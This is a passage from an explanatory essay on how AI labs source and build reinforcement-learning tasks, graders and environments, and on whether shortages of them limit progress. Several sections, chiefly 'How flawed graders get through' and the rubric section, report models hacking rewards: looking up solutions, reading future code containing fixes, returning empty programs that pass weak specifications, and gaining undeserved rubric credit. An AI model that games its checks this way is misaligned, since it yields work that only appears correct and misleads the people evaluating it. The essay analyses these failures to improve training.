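| Training data | Gain at 16,000 tokens | Gain at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection of about 78,000 problems | +1.1 | – |
| Best filtered subset of the collection | +5.8 | −3.9 |
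| Direct variations on hard problems | +5.6 | −0.3 |
| *MagicBeanStalk* problems | +8.6 | +1.5 |

As with the filtered subset, much of the gain therefore seems to come from reaching answers in fewer tokens. But on 47 harder competition problems, the model still led by 10.9 points at 32,000 tokens, so it had probably learned some mathematics too.

The method also works with a small starting set of questions. Lu and colleagues turned 340 expert-written finance questions into about 14,200 usable ones, and training on them raised a 4B model's scores on two finance benchmarks by 6.9 and 2.4 points.

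The method's main weakness is the reliability of its answers. When three frontier models checked 150 of the maths problems, all three rejected the stored answer to 8% of them, and no majority accepted the stored answer to a fifth. Some of those answers may be right but hard to confirm. The method also needs a model that can solve the original problem, so it can't make tasks from problems that no model can solve, which are the ones a frontier lab would most like to use.

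### Letting models build whole environments

In computer-use tasks, a model operates applications through the screen. Each task requires an application, a starting state with suitable files or messages, and a grader that inspects the result. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CUA-GYM* that an expert needs hours to build one task. They used coding agents to make 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which are imitation web applications that agents also wrote.

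Wang and colleagues use different agents to set up a task and to write its grader. The first agent writes scripts that create the starting state and a correctly finished state. The second sees the instruction and both states, but not the scripts, and writes the grader. They separated the jobs because a single agent doing both tended to write graders that checked for its own way of building the finished state. A third agent has the other two revise their work until the grader can distinguish the two states. Other models then vote on each task's quality, and a strong model attempts the task to check that it is possible and that the score matches whether the attempt succeeded.

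RL on about 10,900 of these tasks raised the success rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work, from 54.5% to 62.1%. A 397-billion-parameter model went from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both models had first trained on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the smaller one scored only about 53% after this training, so its gain came from RL. On WebArena, whose websites were not among the training environments, the smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0. Models evidently learn something general from imitation applications, but much of the improvement doesn't carry over to new ones. The imitations also leave out logins, network delays and rare server failures.

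Without such checks, generated environments are often broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) examined 500 websites generated by language models, with 6,842 tasks between them. The average site had 12.4 defects, such as dead links, missing buttons, or prices that differed between pages, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Simple automatic checks, such as tests for broken links, raised that share only to 53.2%. A longer process, in which models looked for defects and repaired them one at a time, raised it to 94.8% and took 18 minutes per site.

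The repairs also improved training. A small model reached a success rate of 58.7% with the full process, but only 38.5% when Zhang and colleagues left out the check that tasks were possible. That model had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a language model.

### How flawed graders get through

An impossible task only wastes compute, but a grader that accepts bad work is worse because training then makes the bad work more likely. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that models had looked up solutions or, in code repositories, read later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Models had become less prone to such reward hacking over the previous year, but it hadn't disappeared.

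The usual difficulty filter keeps a task if a model solves it at least once. This can make this problem worse, because the filter can't distinguish a legitimate solution from one that exploits a flaw. According to Jiaxin Zhang, a system for command-line tasks loses about half of its working candidates at the filtering step.

Suppose a pipeline generates 10,000 tasks, the model can sometimes solve 1,000 of them honestly, and 5% of all graders have a flaw that the model sometimes finds. The filter keeps the 1,000 solvable tasks, 50 of which have flawed graders, and also 450 unsolvable tasks with flawed graders. So 500 of the 1,450 remaining tasks have flawed graders, which raises the share from 5% to 34%. The share rises further as tasks get harder for the model, and hard tasks are what labs most need.

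Even a mathematically perfect checker doesn't prevent this, as Max Tan found with machine-checked programs in the language Dafny. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is valid. Similar flaws inflated the scores in Tan's first experiment. In his second, he removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs after reading the checker's error messages. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, well short of the 58.1% reached in the first experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the first gain was spurious, but the second is a more believable measure of progress.

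Tan's filtering and the repairs to the generated websites both made the supply more useful without adding any tasks. A count of generated tasks, such as 0.7 million or 32,112, is therefore a poor measure of supply unless it is reported with the graders' error rate.

### Whether better environments speed up progress

One argument made in 2025 is that better environments probably won't produce a sudden jump in what models can do, even though so many existing ones are poor. Labs had been improving their environments all along, and those improvements presumably drove part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend consists of many advances, each of which looks large to the people working on it. On this view, better environments help sustain the trend, and progress would slow without them.

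The same argument predicts no sudden change when models start building environments themselves, because they will help people build them long before they can do it alone. The accompanying guess was that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments, and that models would be able to do work of that length reliably in about three years, around 2028.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the prediction of a gradual handover. In *RESYN*, a model wrote the programs, but people chose some of the topics and designed the checks that threw out about half of the results. In *CUA-GYM*, agents built and tested 94 web applications without manual help, so models are further along than the argument implied they would be by now, at least for imitation websites. People still designed the process and decided which kinds of software to imitate. Barber and Denain's interviewees were still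 struggling to find supervisors in early 2026, so automation had not yet removed the need for them.

The prediction about speed is harder to test. Jiaxin Zhang notes that in one system, the average score roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off, which is consistent with useful but limited gains. But that result concerns the number of environments, while the 2025 argument was about their quality. The argument is also difficult to refute, because its supporters can count almost any improvement in environments as part of the existing trend. To test it properly, a lab could train the same model twice with equal compute, once on its environments from a year ago and once on its current ones. No frontier lab appears to have published such a comparison.

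## Extending automatic checking beyond maths and code

Most of the tasks described so far are maths, code or puzzles, because a program can grade those easily. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much training on such problems improves a model's other work. Finding more fields with automatic grading would ease the shortage by supplying new tasks. It would also help if skills carried over from one field to another, because a lab would then need fewer kinds of task.

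Some questions have definite answers that are hard to check. In Toner's example, a proposed way of making a chemical either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. The task of writing a poem that meets certain constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether a poem meets them.

### Office work in copied applications

Barber and Denain's interviewees expected office workflows to be a major source of growth alongside coding. One founder said that labs look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, and that office workflows fit perfectly.

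In one example, the model is given a copy of Excel with raw data in it and has to build a pivot table that shows revenue by region. The grader compares only the finished table with a reference solution, so nobody has to specify the right sequence of clicks. The same approach suits expense reports and customer records, where a grader can check the copied application's database for the right entry.

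Slides and memos are harder to check automatically, because a program can confirm that the file exists but not that it is any good. Kourabi and Patel describe how experts grade GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, by choosing between the model's work and a professional's. Even in software, work that passes the tests may not be good. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes.

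### Rubrics applied by a model

For work like this, a lab can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, and have a language model apply it. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if an answer to a medical question earns 5 points for naming the right drug and 2 for the right dose, but misses 3 for leaving out a warning, it scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

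Grading is cheap. In a small run described in *Autorubric* (2026), a model graded about 12,800 attempts for roughly $12, or a tenth of a cent each. Writing the rubrics costs more because, according to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most of them as of January 2026.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in others. Three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics as a check.

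| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | gpt-oss-120b as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that all three judges rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits that all three judges rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
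| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, then falling | 0.316, still rising |

GPT-4o-mini, used as the grader, was wrong on a tenth of criteria, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave the model was undeserved. Typically it had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a required statement.

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. When the three judges compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what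 an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The judges are models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but all three judges agreed on the direction of the results.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a milder case. The trained model's research plans became more complicated, but machine-learning experts still preferred them overall. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes training with several model graders instead of one, which could cancel out individual errors. But GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b failed in nearly the same ways, and several graders using an incomplete rubric would still overlook whatever it omits.

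### Formal proof

Formal proof has a far more reliable grader but covers far fewer subjects. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. Each task gives the model a statement to prove, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

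An ordinary maths task needs a stored answer, which somebody has to work out and may get wrong. The proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement without an answer key, so a lab can set problems that nobody has solved.

A person or a model still has to translate each problem into Lean. If the translation is faulty, the model being trained can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, much as Max Tan's models satisfied weak specifications with empty programs. An unsolved problem is also useless for training until the model can prove it on at least some attempts.

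False statements can also supply tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), each theorem has its own checking program, and the model must find a case where the statement fails. For example, 2 is a counterexample to the claim that all primes are odd. Imitating example solutions raised a small model's score on MATH500 from 13% to 55%, and training on these tasks then raised it to 65%. The starting score is implausibly low for a recent model, so the overall gain probably overstates what the model learned.

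### Outcomes that nobody can rerun

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a checkable outcome isn't enough. He notes that models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at writing code, even though a program can easily check whether an online order went through.

According to Patel, models need a great many attempts to learn a skill. To find out which action made the difference, a lab has to compare attempts that started from the same state. It therefore needs an environment that it can copy thousands of times and reset at will, a property he calls "grindability".

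| Setting | Outcome to check | Can a lab run a thousand identical attempts? | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Tests pass | Yes, each in its own copy | Minutes to hours |
| Live shop website | Order placed | No, the shop detects and blocks the bots | Minutes |
| Court case | Case won | No, each case happens once | Months or years |
| New business | Profit | No, the market changes and reacts | Years |

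The gap that puzzled Patel may be closing, since the larger model trained for *CUA-GYM* completes 72.6% of the tasks in a desktop work benchmark. His argument still holds for the last two rows, where a lab can't make a copy.

Training doesn't strictly require repeated attempts at the same task. GRPO does, because it compares the attempts in a group, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used a method that makes one attempt at a time and has a second network estimate the expected score. Even so, each of their small runs took about 60,000 scored attempts, and nobody can start that many businesses to learn which strategies work.

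Laboratory science falls in between. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 per experiment, testing a group of 64 attempts would cost $32,000, enough to buy 16 tasks at the top of the usual price range. The company Periodic Labs is building a physical laboratory to score attempts this way anyway.

### Building simulators or learning on the job

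One reply is that models can build the missing simulators. Patel accepts this for software, and expects computer use to improve greatly once models can write faithful copies of applications. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more general approach, in which a language model learns to predict what an environment would return after each action. Such a model could simulate an application that nobody has copied. But another model grades most of its predictions against a rubric, so the simulator may inherit some of the errors described above.

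*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil of Mechanize, 2025) agrees that a simple scoring script can't measure whether a model would make an effective lawyer, and concludes that developers must build environments that simulate reality faithfully. Reed doubts that this is possible for markets. A simulated start-up needs simulated customers, but nobody knows what real customers will pay for until they can buy it, so the model would be training on the designer's guesses.

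An anonymous reader of Patel's earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests a way around some of this. Thousands of copies of a model could report which skills they lack at work, and other copies could build environments to train those skills. The reader concedes that this wouldn't teach a model to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

Patel favours learning from deployment. A model might work with someone for a week, with all the documents, mistakes and corrections in its context (the text it can draw on while working). If the user approves of the week's work, the model with that context becomes the teacher. Training then changes the weights until the model makes similar predictions without the context, a technique called on-policy self-distillation. It needs no grader for the job itself, and it gives the model feedback on every token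 instead of one score at the end.

However, it can only preserve what the model learned during the week. Existing systems that learn from use tend to learn one narrow thing from a huge number of people. For example, the code-completion model in the editor Cursor learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Companies may also refuse to share what happens inside them. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

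### How far skills carry over

AI labs are betting that they won't need an environment for every job. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared RL with the early days of pre-training. GPT-1 generalised badly after training on a narrow collection of fiction, and generalisation improved greatly with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expects a similar improvement as RL spreads from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said that skills already carry over substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though he had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

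Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, which hadn't yet gone through RL. They trained one copy on 5,000 maths problems with automatically checked answers and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, scored the chat responses without access to correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before RL | After maths with automatic checks | After chat with a reward model |
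|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on maths raised the code score by 24 points, but training on chat raised it by just as much. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning to answer questions carefully, which a frontier model can already do, and had little to do with mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths barely helped with code.

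Conversation improved too, but much less than with the reward model. A model trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the one trained on 5,000 maths problems. For conversation, at least, closing the gap required a different way of scoring answers rather than more checkable questions.

Other evidence on maths is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and finds that only some carried their gains in maths over to other fields. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), where models learned to pick the best of several answers, training on maths helped with code more than training on code helped with maths. The paper attributes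 this to software tests being a less reliable grader than a symbolic check of a maths answer. If so, the reliability of the grading can matter more than how close the training subject is to the target subject.

Skills learned by acting in an environment seem to transfer less well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a household simulation and a crafting game. The model's score rose by 15 to 65 points in the environment it was trained in and by about 3 points on average elsewhere. Training on search questions raised its score in the web shop from 29 to 47, but training in a simple grid world lowered it to 10.

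Skills carried over well within one environment. A model trained only on the easy tasks in the web shop improved by 60 points on the hard ones. A lab may therefore need many environments but only a few tasks in each. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) suggests choosing environments that show the model a lot of information and require complex planning, because training in them transfers best.

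This doesn't refute Amodei, because five small environments are closer in breadth to the fiction GPT-1 was trained on than to the internet text used for GPT-2. Reed objects that after more than a year of heavy RL, labs should have stronger evidence than an analogy with pre-training.

### From benchmarks to months of work

All of these measurements compare one short benchmark with another. In Xi and colleagues' tests, the model had at most 20 turns. A gain of a few points in an unfamiliar web shop is weak evidence that a model could run a shop for six months, and nobody appears to have measured transfer to work of that length.

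Patel suspects it is weak. He cites Amodei's remark that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than they were trained on. But that may be a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and Patel admits he might be reading too much into the remark.

A more substantial reason, given in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, is that it is hard to work out which steps deserve credit when a very long attempt receives only one score at the end. Attempts at maths and code problems ran to 10,000–100,000 tokens when the article appeared, while the ambitious tasks under discussion would take 1 million to 100 million. Harder tasks also leave less room for running many attempts in parallel. The article speculates that OpenAI's Deep Research, which spends millions of tokens on a query, improved through training on individual skills such as browsing, and that its long reports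 come from letting the model run for longer. If so, short tasks can contribute a good deal to long work, provided the work breaks down into steps the model has practised. But running a business for six months also involves learning things that nobody could have put in the training set.

### Would shortages stop progress?

Forethought's September 2026 analysis separates three kinds of shortage. A lab short of quantity needs more tasks like those it has, at the same difficulty. A lab short of quality needs tasks that teach the same skills to a higher standard. A lab short of coverage has no tasks for some skills. Mechanize's 10,000 years of task-time concerns quantity. The maths problems that gpt-oss-120b always solved illustrate a shortage of quality, since more of the same would not have helped. Xi and colleagues' results suggest a problem with coverage.

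Forethought expects the quality of training tasks to become harder to raise once models surpass people. Developers now draw on human experts, or have models rebuild software that people have already written. For tasks beyond human level, an AI system would have to create the material itself. This would take more work, but it is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Forethought argues that the extra difficulty slows each step by a similar proportion, so if each generation of AI would otherwise arrive faster than the last, it still will.

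The number of jobs that training can cover depends on how much data a model needs to learn each one. People learn a new job from a tiny fraction of the data a model needs, so a better learning algorithm could in principle match them. Forethought expects an algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on other jobs too, just as the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. With an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, a modest amount of data would be enough. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience.

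Forethought concludes that task shortages will slow progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. But this estimate applies to a period in which AI systems already do AI research as well as people and can look for a better algorithm themselves, so it doesn't settle whether today's labs have enough tasks. Forethought says shortages might significantly delay the start of that period. RL still seems to generalise fairly poorly, and labs might have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job.

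Reed doubts that labs can build those environments quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he points to skills such as research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters, which people mostly learn through experience and never write down. Better learning algorithms don't help where there is no data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier labs, told Transformer that expertise is the main constraint even on narrower tasks. For example, training a model to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in what it reads) takes specialists in attacking models, and there are few good ones.

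Patel raises a different objection in his December 2025 essay. Labs are paying to teach models to use Excel and web browsers, which he thinks would be strange if they expected an automated researcher to solve learning in general soon. He also finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability. The anonymous reader replies that the system wouldn't have to do this alone. If models took over the coding and helped to analyse experiments, they might compress 5 to 15 years of ordinary research into 1 to 3.

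One advantage of AI research over law or business is that the labs do it themselves. They can see where a model fails, consult their own experts and build a task that targets the failure. Much of the work also has a measurable result, such as a faster program or a lower error rate. It is harder to train a model to choose what to research, because finding out whether a choice was good can take months and a lot of compute, which makes the process impractical to repeat thousands of times.
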